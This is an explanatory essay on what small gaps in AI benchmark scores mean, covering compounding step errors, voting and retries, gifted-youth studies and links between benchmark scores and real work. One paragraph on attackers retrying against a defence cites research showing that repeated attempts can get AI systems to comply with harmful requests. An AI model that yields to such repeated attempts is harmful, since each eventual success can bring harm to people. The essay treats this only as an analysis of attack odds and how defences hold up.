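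Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured task length in steps instead of minutes, testing nine mostly older models on four artificial tasks. The p^n form, which assumes constant step accuracy, fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, though, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In one task, which required a tool call at each link of a hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links and 13% with 16. With constant step accuracy, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 links.

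Accuracy may drop suddenly because small internal errors accumulate until they cross a threshold. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) presents a two-parameter formula based on this idea. The formula matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on many repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic.

Success can also decline more slowly than p^n. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a long text depends on a few key decisions, and that errors elsewhere are rare or harmless. If only ten steps in a 1,000-step job could ruin it, A would finish the job 60% of the time and B 82%. If all 1,000 steps could ruin it, neither would have a realistic chance of finishing. The argument draws on other studies of language models and has not been fitted to a benchmark.

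The formula that covers all these cases multiplies together the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps went well enough. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, uses it to analyse METR's data without assuming that steps are equal or independent. A benchmark of separate questions doesn't supply those probabilities, because it measures something closer to the chance of success on a first step than on a step that follows many others.

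### When the last points add little

Small differences in accuracy compound only when errors go uncorrected. Suppose a reviewer catches and fixes 90% of each model's mistakes. A's effective error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and B's from 2% to 0.2%. On a ten-step job, A's success rate rises from 60% to 95% and B's from 82% to 98%, so the gap is back to three points, as it was for a single step. B can still handle a chain 2.5 times as long with the same chance of success, but that advantage matters only for much longer jobs.

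Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took error correction much further. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. A separate call to a language model chose each move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one rival, it wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

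1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The system completed the puzzle without error, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The company's o3-mini made fewer mistakes per step, but Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini because they estimated that the whole job would cost much less.

With voting, A can match B's reliability by making more calls. By the same formula, B finishes a 1,000-step job about 99% of the time if the winning answer at each step must lead by three votes, and A does so with a four-vote lead. A needs about 42% more calls, so it is cheaper overall if each of its calls costs less than 70% as much as one of B's.

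Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one and runs don't keep making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy for the puzzle, so it didn't have to plan. They had to discard answers that were too long or badly formatted, which often came with repeated errors on the same step. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly on their running-sum task.

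Another part of the job may limit the result. In the running-sum experiments, models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers nearly perfectly when they did either alone, but they failed when they also had to keep track of the total. A higher score on a test of lookup or addition would have been of little use in predicting which model could do the job. Factors outside the model may also limit the result. If A and B each design an experiment, and a sound design still fails 70% of the time for reasons neither can control, their overall success rates are 28.5% and 29.4%.

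For some work, moderate accuracy is enough. If someone uses a model to sort 100 unrelated messages and spends five minutes fixing each mistake, B saves 15 minutes compared with A. Because the messages are separate, the time lost grows only in proportion to the number of mistakes. And if a person only wants a few ideas to choose from, one bad suggestion may hardly matter.

### When a model can try again

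Suppose that one success is enough and a reliable check recognises it. With k independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chain formula applies here to failure, because the model fails overall only if every attempt fails. In this case, small differences in accuracy matter most near the bottom of the scale.

| Success on one try | 1 try | 2 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
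|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% |
| 4% | 4% | 8% | 34% | 87% |
| 97% | 97% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Raising the success rate per try from 2% to 4% halves the number of tries needed for an even chance of at least one success, from 34 to 17. Raising it from 97% to 99% makes almost no difference once two tries are allowed. A benchmark might not reliably detect the first change, even though it matters more. On 200 hard items, scores of 2% and 4% mean four and eight right answers, a gap of about 1.2 standard errors.

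Scientific discovery often allows repeated attempts. A mathematician with a computer proof checker can discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that works. A model that rarely succeeds on a single try could therefore still be valuable, as long as each try takes little time and money. But if each test takes a month in a laboratory, there may be time for only three. The stronger model would then have about a 12% chance of making a discovery, still twice the weaker model's 6%.

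An attacker who can try repeatedly may also need only one success, so the defender has to stop every attempt. The attacker often finds out at once whether an attempt worked. If a defence blocks 98% of independent attempts, an attacker with 50 tries has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Blocking 99% reduces that to 39%. Here a one-point difference near the ceiling matters, but it is a difference in the defence's accuracy. If the defender notices the attack and shuts it out after three attempts, the attacker's chances fall to 6% and 3%.

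The retry formula is usually too optimistic when p is an average over many problems. A model that scores 2% might have a 2% chance on every problem, or it might always solve the same 2% of problems and never solve the rest. After 50 tries at each problem, it would have solved 64% of them in the first case but only 2% in the second. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives an upper limit whenever success rates vary across problems.

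METR's data fit the second case better. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs at a given task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. This affects average results over repeated tries. For any one problem a model can sometimes solve, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over many problems, it can fall much more slowly, as a power of that number, because the hardest problems remain unsolved. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this result, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports similar behaviour for mathematics problems and for repeated attempts to make AI systems comply with harmful requests.

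A right answer may be useless without a good way to check it, because nobody can tell it from the wrong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, found at least one right answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems with 100 tries per problem, and to 98.44% with 10,000. Two common ways of choosing among the answers, majority voting and scoring by another model, selected a right answer for fewer of the problems, and this gap widened as the number of tries grew.

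Even a small rate of false approvals can limit what retries achieve. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If a model succeeds on 2% of tries, only about half of the accepted answers are right, however many times it tries. If it succeeds on 4% of tries, about two thirds are right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites evidence from programming tasks that false approvals limit accuracy in this way and that the best number of attempts is often small.

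Retrying a long job from the beginning is also expensive. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that under Ord's constant hazard, the cost of each success rises exponentially with the length of the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour needs two tries on average for a one-hour task, four for a two-hour task and 16 for a four-hour task. Each try is also longer, so the total work, measured in human time, rises from 2 hours to 8 and then 64. Repeating only the failed steps avoids most of this extra work, if each step can be checked.

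### What a score gap leaves out

The same scores of 95% and 98% can therefore lead to very different results, even if both are exact and apply to every step:

| Job | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 95% | 98% |
| 50 steps, with no correction | 8% | 36% |
| 50 steps, with 90% of errors fixed | 78% | 90% |
| 50 steps, with up to ten tries at the whole job and a reliable final check | 55% | 99% |
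| 50 steps, with a three-vote lead required at each | 99% | almost 100% |

To predict how a gap in accuracy between models will affect results, someone has to know how many steps depend on one another, how accurate each model is at those steps partway through the job, and how many errors a person or program will catch before they do damage. If the job allows retries, the result also depends on how much time or money each one takes, whether a success is easy to recognise, and whether a model that failed once is likely to fail again in the same way. It also depends on what else the job requires and how much harm a mistake does.

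Compounding magnifies measurement error as well as real differences, so the scores must also be precise. If A's 95% comes from 200 items, its standard error is about 1.5 points. A's chance of finishing the uncorrected 50-step job would then be 3% instead of 8% if its true accuracy were one standard error lower, and 17% if it were one standard error higher. For B, the same calculation gives 22% and 61%.

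## Differences within the top one percent of human test-takers

The arithmetic of compounding shows that a small gap near a ceiling can matter, but not that it usually does. Psychologists have been collecting direct evidence on this question in people for half a century. The best of it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. SMPY has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able Americans, most from about age 12, to find out whether differences in their early test scores predict what they achieve as adults. Many of the participants have stronger verbal than mathematical ability.

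### Giving twelve-year-olds a university entrance test

Most such children score near the maximum on ordinary school tests, which hides the differences between them. Stanley's solution was above-level testing, or giving children a test written for older students. Children who scored in about the top 3% on a standard school test could take the SAT, the American university entrance exam, four or five years early. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, report that these children's SAT scores were spread out in the same way as those of high school students. A mathematics score of 500 out of 800 before age 13 put a child in the top 1 in 200, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

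The early SAT provides test information at these children's level of ability, as harder items do for strong AI models. The children have to take it early because they would reach the ceiling later. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) note in a later review, *Intellectual Precocity*, that if one SMPY group had waited until 17 or 18 to take its tests, essentially everyone would have hit the ceiling. The SAT also can't separate the best students of the usual age. Kell and Wai (2019) report in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that more than 2,000 members of the high school class of 2018 got a perfect score.

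The test probably also measures something slightly different in twelve-year-olds. Few of these children had studied algebra, so they had to reason through problems that older students had learned to solve in class.

At summer programmes, children who had scored at least 500 could learn a full high school course in three weeks, and those who had scored at least 700 could learn at least twice as much in that time.

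The size of the differences is harder to estimate. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) estimated the average IQ of 320 participants at that level as 186. On the IQ scale it used, the top 1 in 10,000 starts at about 160, and if IQ follows a normal curve, only about one person in 26 million would reach 186. The paper's formula extrapolates from SAT scores. It treats one standard deviation among talent-search children, an already select group, as one standard deviation in the whole population, which probably inflates the result. As with AI benchmarks, the order of the scores is more trustworthy than the distances between them.

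### What the high scorers did as adults

SMPY's first three cohorts had successively higher entry requirements, and Kell and Wai compare their later achievements.

| | Top 1% | Top 0.5% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum SAT score (mathematics or verbal) | 390 or 370 | 500 or 430 | 700 or 630 |
| Years of testing | 1972–74 | 1976–79 | 1980–83 |
| Participants | 1,383 | 592 | 320 |
| Average age at latest count | 53 | 48 | 38 |
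| Doctorate (by early 30s) | 24% | 31.4% | 44% |
| Patent | 5.4% | 12.6% | 15% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 21.2% | 32.2% | 24% |
| Grant from the National Science Foundation | 2.3% | 3.8% | 6% |
| Grant from the National Institutes of Health | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3% |

About 2% of Americans have a doctorate and about 1% hold a patent, so all three groups did remarkably well by comparison. The top 0.01% were 1.8 times as likely as the top 1% to have a doctorate. They were 2.8 times as likely to have a patent, even though they were 15 years younger at the time of SMPY's count. The corresponding odds ratios, which compare the odds of success in two groups, are 2.5 for doctorates and 3.1 for patents.

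The comparison between the top 0.5% and the top 0.01% is less clear. The higher-scoring group's lead in doctorates is 3.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, but its leads in patents and National Science Foundation grants are only about 1 and 1.4 standard errors. The top 0.5% were well ahead on publications. Their ten extra years may explain some of that lead, but these figures don't show how much.

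The cohorts also differ in ways other than ability. Most of the first cohort came from Maryland, while the third came from all over the country and started work nearly a decade later. Comparing people within a cohort avoids some of these problems. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow did this in 2005 with 1,975 participants tested in the 1970s, all in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) summarises their finding that, by age 33, the top quarter had earned significantly more patents, more doctorates in mathematics and science, and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities than the bottom quarter.

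The 2021 review similarly compares more than 2,300 participants by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. More than 25 years after the test, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a publication, a patent or an income in the top 5%.

Formal qualifications can't fully explain why higher scorers were more likely to patent or publish. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) grouped 1,586 participants, whom they had tracked for more than 25 years, by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, master's or doctorate. Within each group, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the mathematics score from age 13 or earlier. According to the 2021 review, similar findings hold after allowing for the calibre of the university. The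 higher scorers may still have had better schooling before university.

Makel and colleagues (2016) looked for the same high achievement in a second group, 259 people whom Duke University's Talent Identification Program had selected by the top-1-in-10,000 standard. The 2021 review sets the two groups side by side:

| | Duke | SMPY |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% |
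| Peer-reviewed publication | 39% | 24% |
| Patent | 9% | 15% |

Both groups far exceeded the rates in the general population. But people selected by the same cut-off differed from each other about as much as people at different levels of ability did. The Duke group's patent rate was lower than that of SMPY's top 0.5%. The replication confirms that people at the top-1-in-10,000 level achieve an unusual amount, but because everyone in the Duke sample was at that level, it alone doesn't test whether they do better than people slightly below them.

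### Level and pattern

A high score doesn't determine the field in which someone will excel. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues divided their 320 participants by whether their mathematics and verbal scores differed by more than one standard deviation. Of those much stronger in mathematics, 69% pursued a first degree in mathematics, physical science, engineering or computing, compared with 29% of those much stronger verbally. The figures for humanities and arts degrees were 8% and 42%.

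Ferriman-Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, conclude from such results that within the top 1% in quantitative reasoning, the level of people's ability predicts how much they achieve, and the pattern of their abilities predicts in which fields. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, report that in a 2007 SMPY study by Park, Lubinski and Benbow, mathematics and verbal scores together likewise predicted the level of achievement, while a tilt towards mathematics predicted creative work in science and technology.

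Abilities that the SAT doesn't measure also help predict the field in which people succeed. In the late 1970s, SMPY tested 563 participants on spatial abilities such as picturing objects in three dimensions. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which of four fields these 160 had succeeded in, and spatial scores accounted for a further 7.5%.

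Tests that are too easy hide differences in people's relative strengths as well as in their overall ability. A child who scores near the maximum in every subject seems equally good at all of them, and some educators concluded that gifted children could succeed at almost anything. Lubinski and Benbow attribute this idea, known as multipotentiality, to easy tests. Similarly, two AI models that both score 98% in mathematics and 98% in law could have very different strengths.

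Interests can outweigh a difference in test scores. In 2003 and 2004, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 members of SMPY's top-1-in-10,000 cohort with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading American mathematics, engineering and physical science programmes. Both groups were in their mid-30s, and similar shares held tenured or tenure-track posts at top-50 universities. But 26.6% of the former graduate students held patents, compared with 14.5% of the SMPY group and 19.0% of the SMPY members who had qualified through mathematics. Unlike the SMPY members, who were selected by a single test before age 13, the graduate students had already chosen technical careers when they were selected.

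### Why correlations shrink at the top

Height is an advantage in basketball, but among professional players it barely correlates with performance, and the correlation is sometimes negative. Almost all professionals are tall, so height can explain little of the difference between them. Statisticians call this weakening of a correlation "range restriction," and Kell and Wai argue that it has led researchers to underestimate how much traits matter among experts.

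Suppose that ability follows a normal curve and correlates at 0.5 with some measure of achievement in the whole population. Within the top 1%, the standard deviation of ability is only about 0.31 of the population's. If r is the correlation in the population and u is this ratio of standard deviations, the correlation within the top 1% is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If ability and achievement correlate at r = 0.5 in the whole population, and the standard deviation of ability in the top 1% is 0.31 times that of the population (u = 0.31), the correlation within the top 1% falls to about 0.18. It falls because people in the top 1% differ less in ability, while luck, health and motivation vary as much as before. An extra unit of ability still adds as much to expected achievement as it does anywhere else.

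A ratio of 0.31 is compatible with Lubinski and Benbow's statement that more than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%, because range and standard deviation measure spread differently. Their range runs from the cut-off to the highest scores, so a few extraordinary people can extend it a long way. The standard deviation depends much more on the majority, who are only just above the cut-off.

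A correlation of 0.18 explains about 3% of the variation in achievement, but it can go with large differences in how many people reach a rare achievement. Suppose one person in 1,000 reaches it and the other assumptions stay the same. About 1.4% of people in the bottom quarter of the top 1% would then reach it, compared with about 4.0% in the top quarter, which is nearly three times as many. For an achievement that one person in 100,000 reaches, the ratio would be about five.

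In the first of these cases, the correlation between achieving it and being in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter is only 0.08, because the great majority of both groups fail. The score is therefore very useful for predicting which group will produce more successes, but almost useless for predicting whether a particular person will succeed. Similarly, if SMPY's top 1% and top 0.01% cohorts were the same size, the correlation between belonging to the higher cohort and holding a patent would be about 0.16, even though its members were almost three times as likely to hold one.

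### Does extra ability stop mattering?

According to the threshold hypothesis, ability helps only up to a point. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell put that point at an IQ of about 120. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and Robert Pool wrote that among professional scientists, a higher IQ doesn't seem to offer an advantage.

Lubinski and Benbow reply that most research behind such claims could not have found an advantage. They argue that a fair test needs an exam with a high ceiling, a large sample, outcomes that are rare even among very able people, and enough years for careers to develop. Kell and Wai use invented numbers to show the problem with a low ceiling. If 57% of people worth $30 million or more had perfect SAT scores, and so did 59% of billionaires, ability would seem irrelevant to becoming a billionaire, but only because the test was too easy to show a difference. Checking outcomes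 too early can also hide an advantage. If SMPY had checked its cohorts for research grants at age 28, it would have found almost none in any cohort.

Wai and Brown reviewed the wider literature on ability and creativity and found little consistent support for a threshold. Several of the studies that reported one were small, and they placed it at different points. SMPY's directors go further and list some of their papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified" in SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022). That conclusion is fair for a threshold at an IQ of 120 or at the start of the top 1%. But the benefit of each further step in ability could still shrink, and the comparison between the top 0.5% and the top 0.01% doesn't rule out a large decline.

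A large Swedish study is harder to reconcile with SMPY's findings. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched the military test scores of 59,000 men to their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in earnings.

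If ability and income correlated at 0.4 and both followed normal curves, the top 1% of earners would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability, so an average of one standard deviation is unsurprising. But the same model predicts that average ability should keep rising with income, so the plateau is surprising. A low test ceiling can't easily explain a plateau at that level. Family background, or luck that builds on itself, may well matter more than ability in determining who earns the very highest salaries.

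But the Swedish researchers grouped people by income and compared their earlier ability scores, while SMPY grouped people by ability and compared their later outcomes. A brilliant physicist on a professor's salary makes ability look less important in the Swedish study and more important in SMPY. Both findings could also be true, with the chance of a top-5% income rising with ability throughout the top 1%, as SMPY found, and something else determining who earns the most within that top 5%.

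Kell and Wai's evidence on wealth suggests the opposite of the Swedish result. Among Americans with at least $30 million, 33.8% had attended a university whose average test scores were in roughly the top 1%, compared with 43.4% of billionaires. Among politicians, 20.6% of House members and 41.0% of senators had attended such a university. These comparisons are weak evidence about ability, because the university is only a rough proxy for a person's own score, and a rich family can help someone get both an elite education and a fortune.

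In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence on athletes, chess players, musicians and scientists. They found that the best young performers and the best adult performers were mostly different people. In chess, the two groups differed by nearly 90%.

Early performance can be a good predictor of adult performance even when the two groups overlap this little. If early and adult performance correlated at 0.5, only about 13% of the people in the top 1% when young would be in the top 1% as adults. That would be 13 times the share expected by chance, yet 87% of the adult group would not have been in the top 1% when young. The review also found that world-class adults had typically improved more gradually when young and had practised a wider range of activities than the early stars. Regression to the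 mean can't account for that difference, although studying only people who reached a high level may exaggerate it. Early success in a sport or on an instrument also depends heavily on practice, whereas SMPY's children had hardly practised for the SAT.

### Mathematical Olympiad scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad tests students at an even higher level. Each country sends its strongest school-age mathematicians to attempt six very hard problems worth 42 points in total. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed the careers of about 4,700 contestants from 1981 to 2000. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. A ten-point difference, compounded, corresponds to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations.

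These contestants were all far into the top 1%, so scores can still predict research output among people who would all get full marks on most exams. Other factors also matter a lot. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with equally high scores. The gap in publications was about as large as the gap associated with scoring 16 points lower.

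### How far the comparison with AI holds

The human evidence gives good reason to build harder tests. SMPY's participants would have scored nearly the same on a test made for twelve-year-olds, but a harder test at that age revealed differences that were still visible in their careers decades later. Range restriction also means that a weak correlation among leading AI models wouldn't prove their differences are unimportant.

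But the differences that SMPY studied are small only as percentiles. Moving from the top 1 in 200 to the top 1 in 10,000 takes another 200 points on the SAT's mathematics section, or about 1.1 standard deviations of ability in the general population. SMPY shows that people with similar scores on an easy test can differ greatly in ability. It gives much less reason to expect a big gap in what two AI models can achieve when a harder benchmark puts one only slightly ahead of the other.

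There are also far fewer leading AI models than gifted children. Detecting a correlation of 0.18 reliably takes about 240 independent test-takers. With only ten, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Because many AI models are related, ten of them may provide less evidence than ten people would. Researchers have more data on how closely models' scores track useful work across the whole range of scores.

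The SAT worked well for SMPY partly because the children had not learned the material, whereas AI developers often tune their models towards the test.

A child's score also predicted how much the child would later learn. Someone who can master a school course in ten days has an advantage that grows through university and decades of work. A released AI model, by contrast, usually keeps the same weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) until its developer replaces it. It can use notes and tools, but it doesn't turn a small initial lead into thirty years of expertise.

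On the other hand, a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while a person has only one career. If model B is slightly more likely than model A to solve a valuable problem, every copy of B has that advantage, and the extra successes could add up quickly. But the copies all share the same weaknesses, unlike a group of gifted people, whose abilities vary. A's owner may also be able to catch up by running more copies where repeated attempts help.

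Finally, the human results reflect opportunity as well as ability. Of the top-1-in-10,000 cohort, 95% had used some form of acceleration, such as skipping a grade or taking university courses while at school. The talent searches invited high scorers to summer programmes, so some of them received extra teaching because of their scores. Wai and Brown describe an SMPY study in which students with more opportunities in science and mathematics before university later earned more doctorates, patents and tenured posts, even after some allowance for mathematical ability. The developmental psychologist Dona Matthews told Nature (2016) that the emphasis on predicting who will rise to the top risks undervaluing the many children whom the tests miss.

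An AI model's results also depend on circumstances such as its price, the tools it can use and who has access to it. A model at the top of a leaderboard may attract more users and investment, much as a high SAT score earned students a place at a summer school.

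## Whether benchmark scores track useful work

AI models have many benchmark scores, but there are few comparable measurements of their results at work. Four studies from 2026 test parts of the link between the two. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu) examines "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* covers tests of common sense. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues) compares 56 benchmarks with one another. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues) checks whether scores from a programming interface (API), which software uses to reach a model, hold up in the chat window that most people use.

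| Study | Models | Tests | Outcome to predict | Range of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations of 89 models | 12 benchmarks on one leaderboard | The 4 economic benchmarks among them | Wide, up to the leaders of July 2026 |
| *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* | 23 open models, 1 to 72 billion parameters | 4 commonsense tests and 4 revised versions | 8 small sets of reasoning tasks | Wide, with none at the frontier |
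| Desai and colleagues | 53 models from 31 families | 56 benchmarks | The other benchmarks | Wide, from 0.5 billion parameters up |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 chatbot systems from three companies | 9 benchmarks | The same questions in the chat window | Narrow, products of early 2026 |

None of these outcomes is finished work for a client or employer. The first three studies also cover a wide range of models, so their correlations could be much weaker among the leading models alone, whose scores vary less.

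### General ability explains most of the economic scores

Zhu took the scores from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that runs every model under the same conditions. One of the four economic benchmarks, GDPval, imitates professional assignments. The others test command-line work and conversations in which an agent has to use tools.

Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. Replacing the average with three factors (underlying abilities inferred from which scores rise and fall together) raised that to 81%. The improvement was statistically reliable with linear methods, but the three factors did worse than the average with decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall.

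A model that does well on tests of knowledge and coding therefore usually does well on benchmarks that imitate jobs too. But the eleven predictors include the other three economic benchmarks, so part of the predictive accuracy comes from using scores on some imitation jobs to predict scores on others.

For A and B, the size of the errors matters more than the percentage explained. A typical prediction missed by 0.47 standard deviations of the models' scores. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, two models with predicted scores 0.2 standard deviations apart will finish in the predicted order only about 62% of the time. If the leading models were three tenths as spread out as the whole sample, the percentage explained would fall from 77% to about 23%.

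Benchmarks agree with each other partly because newer models beat older ones on nearly everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Zhu points out that a buyer choosing among current models needs a comparison within one release period. It is unclear how much of the agreement would remain in such a comparison. Removing the date trend cut the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for that drop ran from −5 to 33 points.

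Desai and colleagues found a similar overlap between tests with different labels. Model rankings on knowledge tests matched rankings on reasoning tests about as closely as rankings on two reasoning tests matched each other. Rankings on BBQ, which developers often report as a test of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Many BBQ questions describe an ambiguous situation where the right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model may fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice. Safety tests that shared a label, such as "refusal", often put different models at the top.

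The way a test marks answers also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared answer format raised the correlation between two benchmarks twice as much as a shared subject did. Tests that used a language model to grade free answers gave especially similar results. An economic benchmark graded this way could therefore appear to confirm another test's ranking because the same models score well under this kind of grading.

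This study can't settle what the last few points on a benchmark mean, because the team excluded four saturated benchmarks, where the best model scored barely higher than the median one.

### Commonsense tests and related tasks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* reports much weaker links, among much weaker models. It compares models' scores on four common-sense tests, including WinoGrande and HellaSwag, with their scores on eight tasks, such as predicting what a person with a false belief will do. Some correlations were strong, such as the rank correlation of 0.88 between WinoGrande and the false-belief task. But five of the eight tasks had no reliable positive correlation with any of the tests, and one of those five, about what speakers imply, had reliable negative correlations with several tests.

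On average, a model's rank on a commonsense test differed from its rank on a task by six places. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by 7.7 places on average. The top three models on a test and the top three on a task shared at most about one model. Small task sets probably explain some of the mismatch. One set has 31 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of nine percentage points.

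Most of the revised tests ranked the models in much the same order as the originals and predicted performance on the tasks no better. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, which changed the order but predicted the false-belief results much worse, with a correlation of 0.35. Correcting or rewording a test's questions can make its scores more reliable without making the test more like the task.

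### The same questions in a chat window

The study by Wang and colleagues is the closest to the comparison between A and B, because it covers a few strong models and several tests on which they score near the maximum. The team sent identical questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes, five times each, between March and May 2026. They turned off personalisation and, where they could, tools such as web search. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points lower in the chat window, which is more than B's lead over A.

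The models ranked in much the same order through the API and in the chat window when their scores were far apart, but not when they were close. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with scores from about 12% to 63%, the rank correlation between API and chat scores was 0.96. On MMLU, with scores from about 92% to 96%, it was 0.11. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the chat window.

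Because there are only seven systems, the true MMLU correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. But the chat products and the APIs were tested on the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain why the order changed. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the companies serve exactly the same model through both. Adding approximate copies of the chat products' hidden instructions to the API requests left the accuracy gap almost unchanged.

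If a small lead can disappear when only the route changes, it is a poor basis for predicting which model will do better at a different job.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to real work. It measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

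On an older, nearly saturated test, that doubling could have looked like the gap between A and B. Suppose the older test measures the same ability as the index, and success on both rises equally sharply with ability. Going from 21% to 41.3% on the index multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6, which would take a model from 95% to 98% on the older test. The best score's whole rise since the launch, from 2.5% to 41.3%, would take a model from 90% to 99.6%.

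Forecasting in the other direction, from the older test to freelance work, is much harder. If the older test has 200 items, A's 95% and B's 98% are compatible with a wide range of true differences. Someone who knew that A completes 21% of freelance projects could say only that B probably completes between 17% and 69%, which could mean a slight decline or a doubling. With 200 projects, the gap between 21% and 41.3% on the index would be about 4.5 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for the gap between A and B on the older test.

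These figures show what an old test could reveal under favourable assumptions, one of which, equal slopes, is doubtful. They are not scores of the three models. A freelance project can fail if the model misses any one requirement. If a project has 30 independent requirements and a model meets each with its benchmark accuracy, A would complete 21% of projects and B 55%. With the same number of independent requirements, Fable 5.2 would need only 97.1% accuracy on each to reach its score, compared with 94.9% for the other two. But an exam in mathematics or law doesn't measure how accurately a model follows a client's brief.

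Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, tie on the index, so a reliable gap between them on an older test would have wrongly suggested that one was better at freelance work. The tie is approximate, because models with equal scores on 200 projects could still differ by about eight points in their true scores.

A model that scores twice as high is also not necessarily twice as valuable. Fable 5.2 still falls short on 59% of projects, and a client who can't tell which ones has to check them all. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge tasks, even though it scores lower.

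### Code that a maintainer would accept

A second criterion is whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change, meaning accept it into the code. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes this way. This differs from checking whether they pass automatic tests, because a change that works may still ignore the project's conventions or be hard to read.

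Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. This result and the freelance result support each other to some extent, since most freelance projects are quite different from maintaining software. But if only three models were in contention, two unrelated tests would have the same winner by chance one time in three. Both results also come from Anthropic, which developed Fable 5.2 and chose what to publish. FrontierCode can still measure further progress, because the best score is only about 50%.

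### Records from inside AI companies

AI developers also track how well agents do the work of the developers' own staff. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The type of job may therefore be a better guide to whether an agent will finish it than a difference of a few benchmark points between leading models.

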